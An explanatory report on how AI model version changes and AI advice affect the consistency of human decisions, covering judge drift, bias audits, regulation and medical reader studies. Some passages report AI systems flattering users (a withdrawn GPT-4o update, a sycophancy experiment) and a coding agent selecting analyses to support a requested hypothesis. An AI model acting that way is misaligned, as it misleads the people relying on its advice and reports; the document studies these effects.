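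Comparing these results with the original reviews explains the rest of the gap. Opus 4.6 had accepted 65% of the papers in its original reviews but 28% based on its own stripped critiques, a difference of 37 points. For Opus 5.5, the shares were 14% and 7%, a difference of 7 points. The older version had given its papers credit that its written critiques did not reflect, and losing this credit lowered the acceptance rate by another 30 points. Together, the parts account for the whole gap between the two versions' reviews of these papers (−35 + 14 − 30 = −51 points).

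Some of the credit came from having access to the paper. On the 22 papers where Guo also let the scorers see the paper, this part fell from 39 points to 18, and Opus 5.5 became the harsher scorer by 14 points. The critiques still had an effect of 36 points.

Harsher language explains only part of that effect. After another model rewrote all the critiques as neutral lists, those from Opus 5.5 still lowered the accept share by 24 points when GPT-6.1 Sol rated them, compared with 35 points before the rewriting. The Opus 5.5 lists had a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol also checked the weaknesses against the text of 30 papers and found support for 83% of those from Opus 5.5 and 87% of those from Opus 4.6. If that check is reliable, most of the extra weaknesses Opus 5.5 found were real.

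The critiques accounted for even more of the drop in the Gemini pair, 51 of 71 points. In a pair of OpenAI models, they accounted for only 4 of 25 points when the scorers could not see the papers, but 21 when they could.

These results suggest that hiding the AI's score and showing staff only its reasons would often fail to prevent version drift for an employer. A person who reads 27 objections to a paper will probably think less of it than one who reads 12, even if neither sees a rating.

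### Severity and ranking

In Guo's data, each model also estimated every paper's percentile among all submissions. On 57 papers, the estimates of Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 had a correlation of 0.73, even though the shares of papers they accepted differed by 44 percentage points. Two runs of the same version had correlations of 0.94 and 0.87 on the main sample. The versions therefore differed mostly in how favorably they judged papers overall, but they also ranked the papers differently, by more than chance would explain.

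Using ranks removes the difference in rating level between versions. If each version accepts the top 30% of papers by its own estimates, the two Opus versions agree on about 46 of 56 papers, compared with 32 using raw ratings. For the Gemini pair, agreement rises from 27 to 50 out of 60. Agreement with the human reviewers' ratings hardly changed, so using ranks made the decisions more consistent but not more accurate.

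This remedy suits a conference with a limited number of places, but an insurer could not sensibly pay the best 30% of each month's claims. It would have to reset its threshold for each new version by checking the scores against cases that people have already decided.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that a new model version can lose resolution, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish between cases, as well as shift its scores or weigh the criteria differently. When Mistral's version 3.2 replaced 3.1, 93% of the scores landed on a single value. Setting a new threshold cannot fix this loss of resolution, because a threshold cannot separate cases that have the same score.

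### A bias that outlasted the audited models

Facchini asked whether a bias audit still describes a model a year later. In the audit, models read a startup's pitch and a short profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. Facchini varied the founder's name and university but kept the pitch the same. The audit ran in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 calls in total. The last round added five more pitches.

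On the original pitch, founders from Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua received more money than founders from less prestigious universities in all 16 runs, across five providers. But the size of this bias, which Facchini measures as the gap between the average amounts divided by the standard deviation of the amounts, ranged from 0.17 to 0.88.

Only GPT-4.1 was still available under its old name after a year. The advantage it gave elite universities had fallen from 0.47 to 0.37 (from about €17,000 to €13,000), although the requests were exactly the same. Five weeks later it was 0.38. When Facchini tested nine effects together, including those of gender, origin and the country of the university, the overall pattern had changed more than chance would explain (*p* = 0.005). But no single effect changed reliably in the strictest analysis, and the 2025 records do not show which model answered. This is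 moderate evidence that a fixed snapshot changed, but it does not establish the cause.

The other models changed more between versions. DeepSeek's old model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,000 more. The average gap across all founders, including those who got nothing, more than doubled, from about €31,000 to €75,000. An auditor who checked only the amounts paid to funded founders would have reported that the bias had shrunk by two-thirds.

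### Versions that hardly differ

Some version changes make little difference. *Changing Tunes* tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with 200 questions on 12 political topics every week for 36 weeks. The answers generally stayed neutral but moved slightly to the right over time, and the shifts often coincided with new releases. The models also increasingly hedged. This could reduce agreement between users even when the political position stays the same, because users can interpret a hedged answer in more ways.

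*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared how accurately successive releases of the MiniMax model judged other models' answers on three tests. Accuracy differed by at most 2.2 percentage points from one release to the next, and none of the nine comparisons showed a statistically reliable difference.

As with rewording, though, the average can stay steady while individual answers change. Two versions that each answer 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly could disagree on as many as 80% of them, if they never made the same mistake. In a similar case from Guo's comparisons, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna both placed 0% of the papers on the accept side, but the correlation between their percentile estimates was only 0.10. An editor who checked only the accept share would have missed that the two versions ranked the papers in almost unrelated orders.

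### Telling drift from chance

Some answers will differ between two versions just because the model is sampling. Suppose the old version says yes to a case with probability *p* and the new one with probability *q*. One answer from each will differ with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Two answers from the old version differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and two from the new version with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). Subtracting the average of these two from the first expression leaves

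(*p* − *q*)²

which is zero only if the version made no difference to the case. For example, if *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.6, the versions disagree 42% of the time. The old version disagrees with itself 18% of the time and the new one 48%, which averages 33%. The remaining 9 points are 0.3 squared.

A fair comparison needs repeat runs of both versions, because the same version can give different answers to the same case. In Guo's main sample, 68% of papers flipped between the two Opus versions and about 4% flipped on a re-run, so the version change accounts for about 64 percentage points. For the Gemini pair, 71% flipped between versions and about 17% on a re-run, a difference of about 54 points. Once the provider withdraws the old version, an office can make this comparison only if it has already saved repeated answers from it.

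In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) calls the comparison of a model with itself a null test and argues that a "no change" result should come with a limit on how large a change the test could have missed. If no decisions flip in 100 test cases, the true flip rate could still be about 3%. In an office that decides 10,000 files a year, that would be about 300 decisions.

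Kaplan created drift on purpose by training two small models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason step by step before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers to questions about other subjects looked normal until 90% of the training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, they grew steadily worse as the harmful share increased. Providers' updates are not deliberate sabotage, so the effect may not be the same size in practice. The result is still a good reason to test a new version with the settings that staff use.

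Repeating the same questions daily can also help separate drift from chance. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), chatbots scored the same political items every day for about a month. Scores from consecutive days already differed, and most of that difference should be chance. Drift would make the difference grow as the scores get further apart in time. For most of the chatbots, scores of presidential actions given 25 days apart differed on average by only 0.06 to 0.14 points more than scores given one day apart. For Mistral's chatbot, the average difference rose from 0.67 to about 1.0, mostly because the company changed its system once in the middle of the month. The chatbots could search the web in the weeks before the US midterm elections, so news may explain some of the slow growth.

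A sudden change in results may also have a simpler cause than a model update. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) tested a dated GPT-4o snapshot through a reseller and found a strong effect in all eight May runs but in none of the eight June runs. Liu concluded that OpenAI must have silently updated the model. However, the effect returned when Liu tested the same snapshot through another service on 27 June. A temporary fault, or a different model behind the reseller's label, would explain these results at least as well as an update.

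### Changes that providers have described

Providers sometimes confirm that a model's behaviour changed, and the causes they give vary. In July 2023 OpenAI conceded that with new versions of GPT-4 "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse", according to Scientific American.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it, because the update had made the model too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said the update had done well in automated tests and user trials, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. An overly agreeable model leans towards each user's own view, so its advice does little to make colleagues' decisions more consistent. A test that sends one neutral prompt many times would not detect this change, because it appears only when users reveal their opinions.

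Anthropic reported in September 2025 that three infrastructure bugs had degraded some of Claude's answers over the previous weeks. One bug sent requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different purpose. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Users whose requests went to the wrong server were likely to be sent there again. One assessor could therefore have received poor answers for hours while a colleague using the same model name received normal ones. Most version drift changes the advice everyone receives in the same way, but a fault like this also increases the differences between people.

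Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which the version of Grok on the social network X ran with altered hidden instructions. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

Facchini's review of provider documents adds two cases from 2026. On 1 July, Anthropic restored Claude Fable 5, unavailable since 12 June, with a new safety filter but the same underlying model. On 8 October, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced this in its changelog, but the replies contain no notice of it, so an office that never reads the changelog would not have been told of the change.

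### What the rules require when a model changes

New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers since July 2023 to commission an independent bias audit of the automated tools they use in hiring. Each audit is valid for up to a year, whether or not the model changes in that time. Three of the four models in Facchini's first round were no longer available in the same way a year later. An employer that had relied on one of them could hold a valid audit of a model it can no longer use.

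The EU's AI Act comes closer to addressing the problem. A high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. Abraham and Bucknall object that such frameworks do not make clear when a change calls for disclosure or a new evaluation. The definition gives no measure of behaviour, so it is uncertain whether a 52-point drop in the share of cases a model accepts would count.

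The Act also requires the company that offers a high-risk system to monitor it throughout its life. But if the company built the system on another firm's model, that firm decides when the model changes. Facchini found no rule in the Act that sets a notice period for such changes.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the modifications they intend to make, how they will test each one and what the risks are. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those modifications without a new application. This works well for a company that trains its own model, but a company that rents a language model cannot easily describe what its supplier will do next year. It would need a snapshot that stays available, or a copy of the model on its own servers.

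Facchini proposes that audits be repeated when the model changes, rather than on set dates, and that every reply state which version produced it. Abraham and Bucknall would require disclosure or a new evaluation when a model gains certain capabilities, when its behaviour drifts or when the provider changes a component. They also want legal protection for benchmarking in the public interest, because the terms of six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking or competing uses in ways that may discourage outside tests. A trigger based on behaviour would need a threshold well above the normal variation between runs of the same model. Otherwise, providers would have to report differences that a second run of the old model would also have produced.

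## Experiments on whether AI advice makes people agree

Models whose answers vary could still make the people who consult them more consistent, because people vary a good deal without them. The direct test is to run a noise audit twice, once with AI advice and once without. Most such experiments come from medicine, where the AI is usually software that reads images, not a chatbot. Most found that doctors agreed with each other more when they had the software.

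### Doctors who read the same images twice

In a reader study, several doctors interpret the same images once without AI and once with an AI's output. Researchers usually leave a gap, called a washout period, between the two rounds so that the doctors forget their first answers.

Five recent studies cover very different tasks. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), pathologists graded biopsies from the larynx on a four-step scale from normal tissue to invasive cancer. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues, 2026), physicians looked for abnormalities in still images, a third of which contained one. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues,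 2025), radiologists marked fractures in X-rays of children with brittle-bone disease.

Solass, Desteffani and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Scoring Improves Interobserver Agreement in Breast Cancer Biomarker Evaluation*, included medical students with no background in pathology among their readers. The readers measured four proteins that guide treatment. The figures below are for one of them, Ki67, a sign of how fast cells are dividing. Ponsiglione, Di Costanzo and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, had radiologists and trainees rate scans for suspected cancer on a standard five-point scale.

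| Task | Readers | Cases | Order and washout | Agreement without AI | Agreement with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larynx biopsies | 8 pathologists | 115 slides | Random order, at least 2 weeks | 0.616 | 0.736 |
| Fetal ultrasound | 13 physicians | 750 images | At least 28 days | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| Fractures | 7 radiologists | 107 examinations (336 images) | Unaided first, 8 weeks | 0.52 | 0.74 |
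| Breast cancer (Ki67) | 3 medical students | 50 cases | Unaided first, 4 weeks | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| Breast cancer (Ki67) | 2 pathologists | 50 cases | Unaided first, 4 weeks | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Prostate MRI | 6 radiologists and trainees | 100 patients | Unaided first, no washout | 0.584 | 0.573 |

Comparing the two figures within a row is safer than comparing figures from different rows, because the studies measured agreement differently. Most used some form of kappa. The larynx study's version gives partial credit when two pathologists choose neighbouring grades, which raises the result. The choice of measure can affect the figure more than the AI does. In the prostate study, the unaided kappa was 0.584 for all six readers together, but between 0.83 and 0.90 for pairs of readers with similar experience when near misses earned partial credit. The ultrasound figures are Kendall's tau-b, a rank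 correlation, so they are not percentages of cases, although the paper's abstract gives them as 26% and 72% agreement.

The larynx study found one of the smaller gains, but its result is probably the most trustworthy, because Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues randomly chose which pathologists started with the AI. In the fracture and breast cancer studies, everyone read unaided first, so practice could account for some of the improvement. Pauling and colleagues suggest that future studies include readers who never use the AI, which would measure the effect of practice.

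Part of the ultrasound gain may come from the software's on-screen list of abnormalities rather than from its AI. The physicians did not know which eight abnormalities the software covered. Working alone, they could report anything they noticed, but the software's screen listed the abnormalities to consider in each view. A printed checklist might also have made their answers more alike. The ultrasound and breast cancer papers, which report the largest gains, both had co-authors employed by the companies that sell the software.

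Smaller gains may be more typical. In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, the kappa among five clinicians rose from 0.49 to 0.61. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a preliminary study from Singapore, kappa rose by 0.03 to 0.06 in each of three experience groups, but chance could explain each increase.

### Why the prostate readers did not converge

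Ponsiglione and colleagues had each reader score a scan alone and then again with the AI immediately afterwards. The readers changed only 35 of their 600 scores. Even an AI that gives consistent answers cannot make people agree if they rarely change their own answers in response.

An earlier study of the same software did see agreement rise, from 0.22 to 0.36, on whether a scan scored at least 4 out of 5. Ponsiglione and colleagues list three differences that might explain this. The earlier study checked answers against a consensus of experienced radiologists, used an older version of the scoring rules and included a washout period. The consensus cannot be the reason, because agreement between readers does not depend on which of them is right. The washout period seems a more likely cause, because readers who have just committed to a score have some reason to defend it that they would not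 have if they saw the AI's output before settling on one. The readers in the earlier study also disagreed more to begin with, which left more room for improvement.

If the washout explains the difference, an employer that asks staff to record their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer should expect less convergence than most reader studies report, which could help when the AI is wrong. The prostate readers' main changes were wrong about as often as right. They lowered 15 suspicious scores, 5 of them for patients with significant cancers, and raised 8 low scores, only 1 of them for such a patient.

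### When agreement rises and accuracy falls

Kappa between colleagues rises whenever an AI brings them to the same answer, even a wrong one. Accuracy also rose in most of these studies, because the AI was usually right. In the ultrasound study, for example, physicians detected 88.5% of the abnormalities with AI and 54.2% without it. But the AI contradicted the expert reference standard in 12% of cases, and physicians followed it in 70% of its misses and 76% of its false alarms.

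In the fracture study, agreement grew partly because radiologists left the same spots unmarked. The AI alone was correct on 75% of examinations and the average radiologist on 83%, but radiologists who used the AI reached 91%. This is possible because they and the AI made different mistakes. With AI, each radiologist marked an average of 36 false fractures instead of 59, but also found fewer of the 206 real ones (159 instead of 165).

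The losses came mainly from marks that radiologists withdrew. Radiologists were right 89% of the time when they followed the AI in adding a fracture, but only 54% of the time when they followed it in withdrawing one. On average, each radiologist withdrew 35 marks in line with the AI, and 16 of these were real fractures. One X-ray of a boy's thigh showed three fractures, and the AI marked none of them. Only a few radiologists had found two of the three when they worked alone, and some of them changed their answers to "no fracture" in the second round, which put them in agreement with the colleagues who had missed those fractures from the start.

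The larynx study contains similar cases with more serious consequences. The AI failed to recognise 6 of the 39 invasive cancers. On those six slides, the pathologists missed the cancer in about 40% of their AI-assisted readings, compared with about 6% on the slides where the AI had recognised it. Much of this difference would exist without the AI, because the six slides were hard to read. Some showed crushed tissue or an awkward cut, and in one the cancer lay beneath a normal surface. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues attribute 19 missed cancers to the AI's influence, but the same pathologist had recognised the cancer unaided in only 5 of these readings. Across all the cancer slides, missed readings fell from about 54 to 35 out of 312, so the AI prevented more errors than it caused. The AI had labelled all six of its misses as low-confidence, but the less experienced pathologists still followed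 it.

While these studies relied on the AI's own mistakes, Dratsch and colleagues planted wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes their experiment. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product, and 12 of the suggestions were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

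If these averages held for every mammogram, and everyone who erred after a wrong suggestion chose the category it named, two inexperienced readers would agree 68% of the time after a wrong suggestion (0.198² + 0.802²) and no more than 68% after a right one. Measuring agreement alone would therefore not show whether the suggestion was right. Two very experienced readers would agree about 70% of the time after a right suggestion but only 50% after a wrong one, because about half of them would follow it. Wrong advice therefore produces agreement only if nearly everyone accepts it, and if about half do, both accuracy and agreement fall.

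*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a small experiment in which nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. Without AI, readers at every level of experience rated 60% to 63% of the scans on which the AI raised false alarms as unremarkable. When they saw the false alarms, that share fell to 23% among inexperienced readers and 47% among moderately experienced ones, but stayed at 63% among the most experienced. The largest gap between groups therefore grew from about 3 percentage points to 40.

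Close agreement also does not prove that the readers are skilled. In the breast cancer study, three students with two hours of training in the scoring rules reached a kappa of 0.92 with the software, compared with 0.58 for two certified pathologists without it. The pathologists' own Ki67 percentages became practically identical when they used the software, which suggests that both largely accepted its count. The software's classifications differed from the original hospital reports in 26 instances across the four proteins, most often for Ki67 values close to the 15% threshold. Solass and colleagues did not have these cases re-examined, so they cannot tell whether the readers converged on the right answers.

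Readers can also converge because the best ones get slightly worse. *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection* compared readings of early tooth decay with a reference standard. With AI, agreement with the standard (kappa) rose from 0.59 to 0.66 for dental students and fell from 0.75 to 0.73 for dental radiologists, while the AI alone scored 0.67. Both groups moved towards the AI's level, though the radiologists' change is well within the margin of error.

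The results also depend on which decision researchers record, because AI advice can change a patient's management even when the diagnostic category is correct. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents saw wrong AI estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorized correctly, they changed the patient's management to fit the AI's estimate.

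### Pricing apartments

The reader studies mostly set out to measure accuracy and reported agreement as a secondary result. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues designed one of the first experiments with consistency as a main outcome. They asked 643 members of the US public to estimate the prices of the same 30 apartments in New York City from basic facts such as floor area and monthly fees. Participants then reviewed their estimates in one of five ways:

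1. One apartment at a time, with no help.
2. One at a time, with a price estimate from a statistical model.
3. In 15 randomly chosen pairs.
4. In up to 15 pairs that an algorithm had picked because the participant's ordering contradicted the majority's. For example, someone might have priced apartment A below apartment B when most people would put A higher.
5. In pairs picked the same way, with a message explaining the contradiction.

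The researchers measured inconsistency as the distance between a person's estimate and the average estimate for that apartment. Showing people the model's price reduced this distance by about $122,000. Having them review pairs of apartments chosen by the algorithm reduced it by about $26,000, although these participants never saw a machine estimate and nobody told them whether to raise or lower their own. Telling them about the contradiction made no further difference. Reviewing apartments one at a time without help, or in random pairs, did not reliably make people more consistent.

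To pick the pairs, the researchers had 800 other people compare 1,000 pairs of apartments and trained a classifier on their answers. In 98.4% of cases, it correctly predicted which apartment most people would consider more expensive. This method needs no record of true prices, so a profession could use it where nobody knows the right answer. It also leaves people to work out their own corrections. The method had only about a fifth of the effect of the model's price, partly because participants reviewed only some of their 30 estimates.

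Accuracy also improved, by about $105,000 with the model's price and $33,000 with the chosen pairs. The pricing model was fairly accurate, with an average error of $143,000 on other apartments. In a pilot study on predicting criminal risk, the advice was right only 58% of the time and did not make people significantly more consistent. It increased agreement on some cases, but on others it led some participants to abandon a correct answer they had shared, much as the false alarms did with the brain scans.

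The participants were not estate agents. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues point out that professionals may price apartments more accurately before seeing any advice, and so have less to gain from it.

### One output for everyone

Almost all of these experiments used a single version of the AI and showed every participant the same output for the same case. For example, Pauling and colleagues tested version 1.26 of one product, and Ponsiglione and colleagues tested version VB50 of another. This sets the AI's variation (σₐ²) to zero in the formula for the variance of AI-assisted decisions. The experiments therefore measure how much seeing the same answer makes people agree, and leave out the effect of differences between runs, prompt wordings and versions.

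That is reasonable for image software, because doctors do not put questions to it in their own words. But it is a poor guide to what happens when colleagues consult a chatbot separately, because differences between the answers they get add to their disagreement. A chatbot therefore may not raise agreement as much as these tools did, even if it were equally accurate and people relied on it equally.

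### A flattering chatbot still narrowed the gap

Chatbots might even increase disagreement, because they tend to support whatever view the user expresses, which researchers call sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with 1,510 members of the US public, who each did ten of 30 tasks, including estimating a tax bill, investing money and deciding how much to share with a stranger. Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning. They then decided either alone or after talking with a chatbot for about three minutes. These conversations usually started with a ready-made message that mentioned the participant's leaning.

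On average, 62% of the considerations the chatbot raised supported the user's leaning. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions made more similar choices when they used it. The gap between their average choices was about 1.03 standard deviations without the chatbot and shrank by 0.22 with it. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, though the change was at least marginally significant in only 10 of them.

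Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3% predicted that the chatbot would widen the gap. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that the survey had just asked about sycophancy, which may have brought that danger to mind. The survey also used a slightly different measure for three yes-or-no tasks. By that measure the gap narrowed by only 0.13 standard deviations, which is still the opposite direction from what most of the researchers predicted.

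The most likely explanation is that the chatbot supplied useful information along with the flattery. On tasks with a correct answer, people became more accurate, and the gap narrowed more in conversations where the chatbot mentioned more facts. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it. When they instructed the chatbot to help people feel confident in their leaning, the supportive share rose to 77% and the narrowing almost disappeared, but the gap was no wider than without AI.

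A narrower gap between two groups does not necessarily mean less noise overall. If the groups are equally large and the spread within each stays the same, narrowing the gap by this much removes about 10% of the total variance. But everyone had a separate conversation, so people who leaned the same way could have moved apart, which the average gap would not show. Most of the tasks also involved small sums or hypothetical choices, and the participants were not professionals deciding real cases.

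This is one of the few experiments to vary both the model version and its instructions and measure what people did. With the ordinary instructions, GPT-4o narrowed the gap between people by 0.18 standard deviations and GPT-5.2 by 0.24, a difference that could easily be chance. With the more flattering instructions, GPT-4o still narrowed the gap but GPT-5.2 did not, and that difference is harder to attribute to chance (*p* = 0.015). If an employer keeps the same hidden instructions through a model update, their effect on its staff may therefore change.

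### Twenty AI analysts and one dataset

Analysing data involves many choices, so separate teams can reach opposite conclusions from the same dataset. In a well-known study, 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (*AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, 2026) gave the same question and data to two AI agents that write and run their own code, Claude Code and Codex, and ran each 20 times. The agents worked alone, so the experiment covers the analyses a researcher would receive from an AI, not what the researcher would conclude from them.

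In this study, AI did not make everyone analyse data in the same way, which had been one worry. Codex tried about as many statistical models per run as a human team did (18 compared with 16), and Claude Code tried 53. No agent's model exactly matched any of the sampled human models. Still, the agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones, and the most common result in every group was no clear effect.

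The agents' final verdicts varied about as much as the human teams' did. Eight of 72 human teams concluded that the data supported the hypothesis, as did 2 of 20 Claude Code runs and 3 of 20 Codex runs. Two human teams picked at random would disagree 20% of the time, two Claude Code runs 19% and two Codex runs 27%. Researchers who each asked an agent to do this analysis could therefore expect little or no more agreement than independent teams reached without one. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) tested four language models on three datasets and also found that separate runs often reached opposite verdicts.

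The prompt had a much larger effect when it called for a particular result. Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, but the number of its 20 runs that supported the hypothesis rose from 2 to 18. For Codex, the number rose only from 3 to 5. A milder prompt, which gave the agent a strong belief in the hypothesis but no instruction to select results, had no reliable effect on either agent's verdicts.

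Two Claude Code runs with the selective prompt disagreed 19% of the time, the same rate as with the neutral prompt, although the majority verdict had reversed. But if one researcher used the neutral prompt and a colleague used the selective one, their verdicts would differ 82% of the time, even with the same agent and data.

Most of the change came from how Claude Code turned its estimates into a verdict. It cited a rule fixed in advance in half of its conclusions with the neutral prompt, but in only 2 of 20 with the selective prompt. One such rule required at least four of six estimates to be negative and statistically significant. Colleagues who want comparable verdicts could write the rule themselves and give it to the agent in every run.

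## Experiments on who follows AI advice and when

Colleagues who receive the same AI advice can still reach different decisions if some rely on it more than others. To reduce this uneven reliance, an employer would need to know who relies on the AI too much or too little, and on which cases. Experiments have been better at identifying the cases than the people.

### Radiologists who underweight the AI

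Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients. For each possible finding, the radiologists gave the probability that it was present and said whether they would treat or follow up. Along with each X-ray, they saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither, depending on the case. The researchers measured accuracy against the pooled opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

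The AI alone matched that standard better than 78% of the participants did. Seeing its predictions reduced the average gap between the radiologists' figures and the AI's by 18%, but did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI never had, reduced their error by 4%.

If every reader had moved the same fraction of the way toward the AI's advice, an 18% smaller gap would mean a reliance weight of about 0.18, about half the 0.37 in the South Korean pension experiment. By the variance formula, about two-thirds of the readers' original variance (0.82²) would remain at this weight, even if they all relied on the AI equally.

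The flat average hides two opposite effects. The AI's predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and reduced it when the prediction was somewhere in the middle. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how people revise a probability:

log-odds with AI = *b* × (strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × (log-odds without AI)

The log-odds are the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The strength of the evidence is the logarithm of how many times as likely the AI's prediction is when the finding is present as when it is absent. An ideal reasoner has *b* = *d* = 1, but the radiologists had *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88. Suppose a radiologist thinks a finding is 50% likely, then sees an AI prediction that is nine times as likely when the finding is present as when it is absent. An ideal reasoner would raise the estimate to 90%, but someone with the radiologists'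 weights would raise it only to 64%.

Their other mistake was to treat the AI's prediction as separate evidence. The AI and the radiologist look at the same X-ray, so part of the prediction repeats what the radiologist has already seen. The best-fitting model was one in which radiologists ignore this overlap. For example, a radiologist might notice a faint shadow and put the probability of a finding at 50%, while the AI puts it at 30% and only 10% of patients have it. Treated as separate evidence, the AI's 30% is well above the base rate and raises the radiologist's estimate. But if the AI's prediction rests on the same shadow, it is a lower estimate from the same evidence and should probably bring the radiologist's estimate down. On average, participants raised their probabilities when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, although correct reasoning would have lowered them.

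This matters more than the underweighting because, in the model, someone who adjusts their judgment too little but in the right direction still gains from the AI, while someone who adjusts it in the wrong direction can lose. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with AI. This would also remove uneven reliance, but the cases left to radiologists would be judged as inconsistently as they are without AI.

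The estimates of the weights *b* and *d* come from the 68 radiologists who read the same patients with and without AI, and the researchers had not preregistered this part of the analysis. The exact values are therefore less certain than the finding that accuracy did not improve.

### Telling real differences from luck

In this sample, 48% of the radiologists became more accurate with AI. If AI made no difference to anybody, about half would still look more accurate with it because they happened to draw easier cases in that condition. The 48% figure is therefore not evidence that AI helps half of radiologists and harms the rest.

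A secondary analysis of the experiment's data, covering 140 radiologists, 324 patient cases and 15 findings, tried to separate luck from real differences. Each radiologist's measured gain is a true gain plus an error that comes from having read only a few dozen cases. The variance of the measured gains is therefore the variance of the true gains plus the average variance of those errors. The errors' variance can be estimated from how much each person's results vary from case to case, and subtracting it leaves the true variance. The analysis then pulls each radiologist's figure towards the average:

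corrected gain = average + (measured gain − average) × true variance / (true variance + error variance)

Suppose the measured gains have a variance of 4 and the measurement errors a variance of 3, so the true gains have a variance of 1. If a radiologist's measured gain is 4 points above average, the estimated true gain is only 1 point above average, a quarter of the measured difference. If the radiologist had read four times as many cases, the error variance would be 0.75 and the estimate would be 2.3 points above average. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage and the method empirical Bayes.

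After the correction, radiologists still differed in how AI changed their error, from a reduction of 1.4 points to an increase of 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 100. The half who gained most improved by 0.47 points on average, and the other half got worse by 0.36. The extremely small *p*-value for the gap between the halves means little, because sorting people by their gains guarantees a gap. AI's effects were small compared with differences in skill, since error without AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points. The effects were larger on the broad question of whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, ranging from 5.6 points better to 8.9 points worse.

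Years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools, all of which an employer could easily look up, did not predict which radiologists would gain from AI assistance. When a model combined all three to sort radiologists into likely larger and smaller gainers, the likely larger gainers improved by 0.07 points and the others by 0.09.

Radiologists' accuracy without AI did not reliably predict their gain from it either. Weaker radiologists seemed to gain substantially more (*p* < 0.001) when the same unaided readings were used to measure both skill and gain, but the relationship was no longer statistically reliable when the two were measured on separate cases. Reusing the readings is misleading because a radiologist who has bad luck on the unaided cases looks weak without AI and much improved with it. Some earlier reports that AI helps the weakest readers most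 may contain this mistake. Agarwal and colleagues mention one predictor from later work, namely how realistically radiologists judge their own accuracy.

Accuracy gains don't measure reliance, because two radiologists who follow the AI equally may gain different amounts if one had more errors for it to correct. But when Agarwal and colleagues estimated the reliance weights *b* and *d* for each radiologist separately, the weights did vary, around averages close to those for the whole group.

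### Physicians who followed wrong advice

Experiments with chatbots seem to show the opposite. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

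Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. The flawed advice contained errors in three of the six cases. If it did not lower scores on the other three, the raw loss in reasoning score on the cases with errors was about 23 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the flawed advice was probably even larger.

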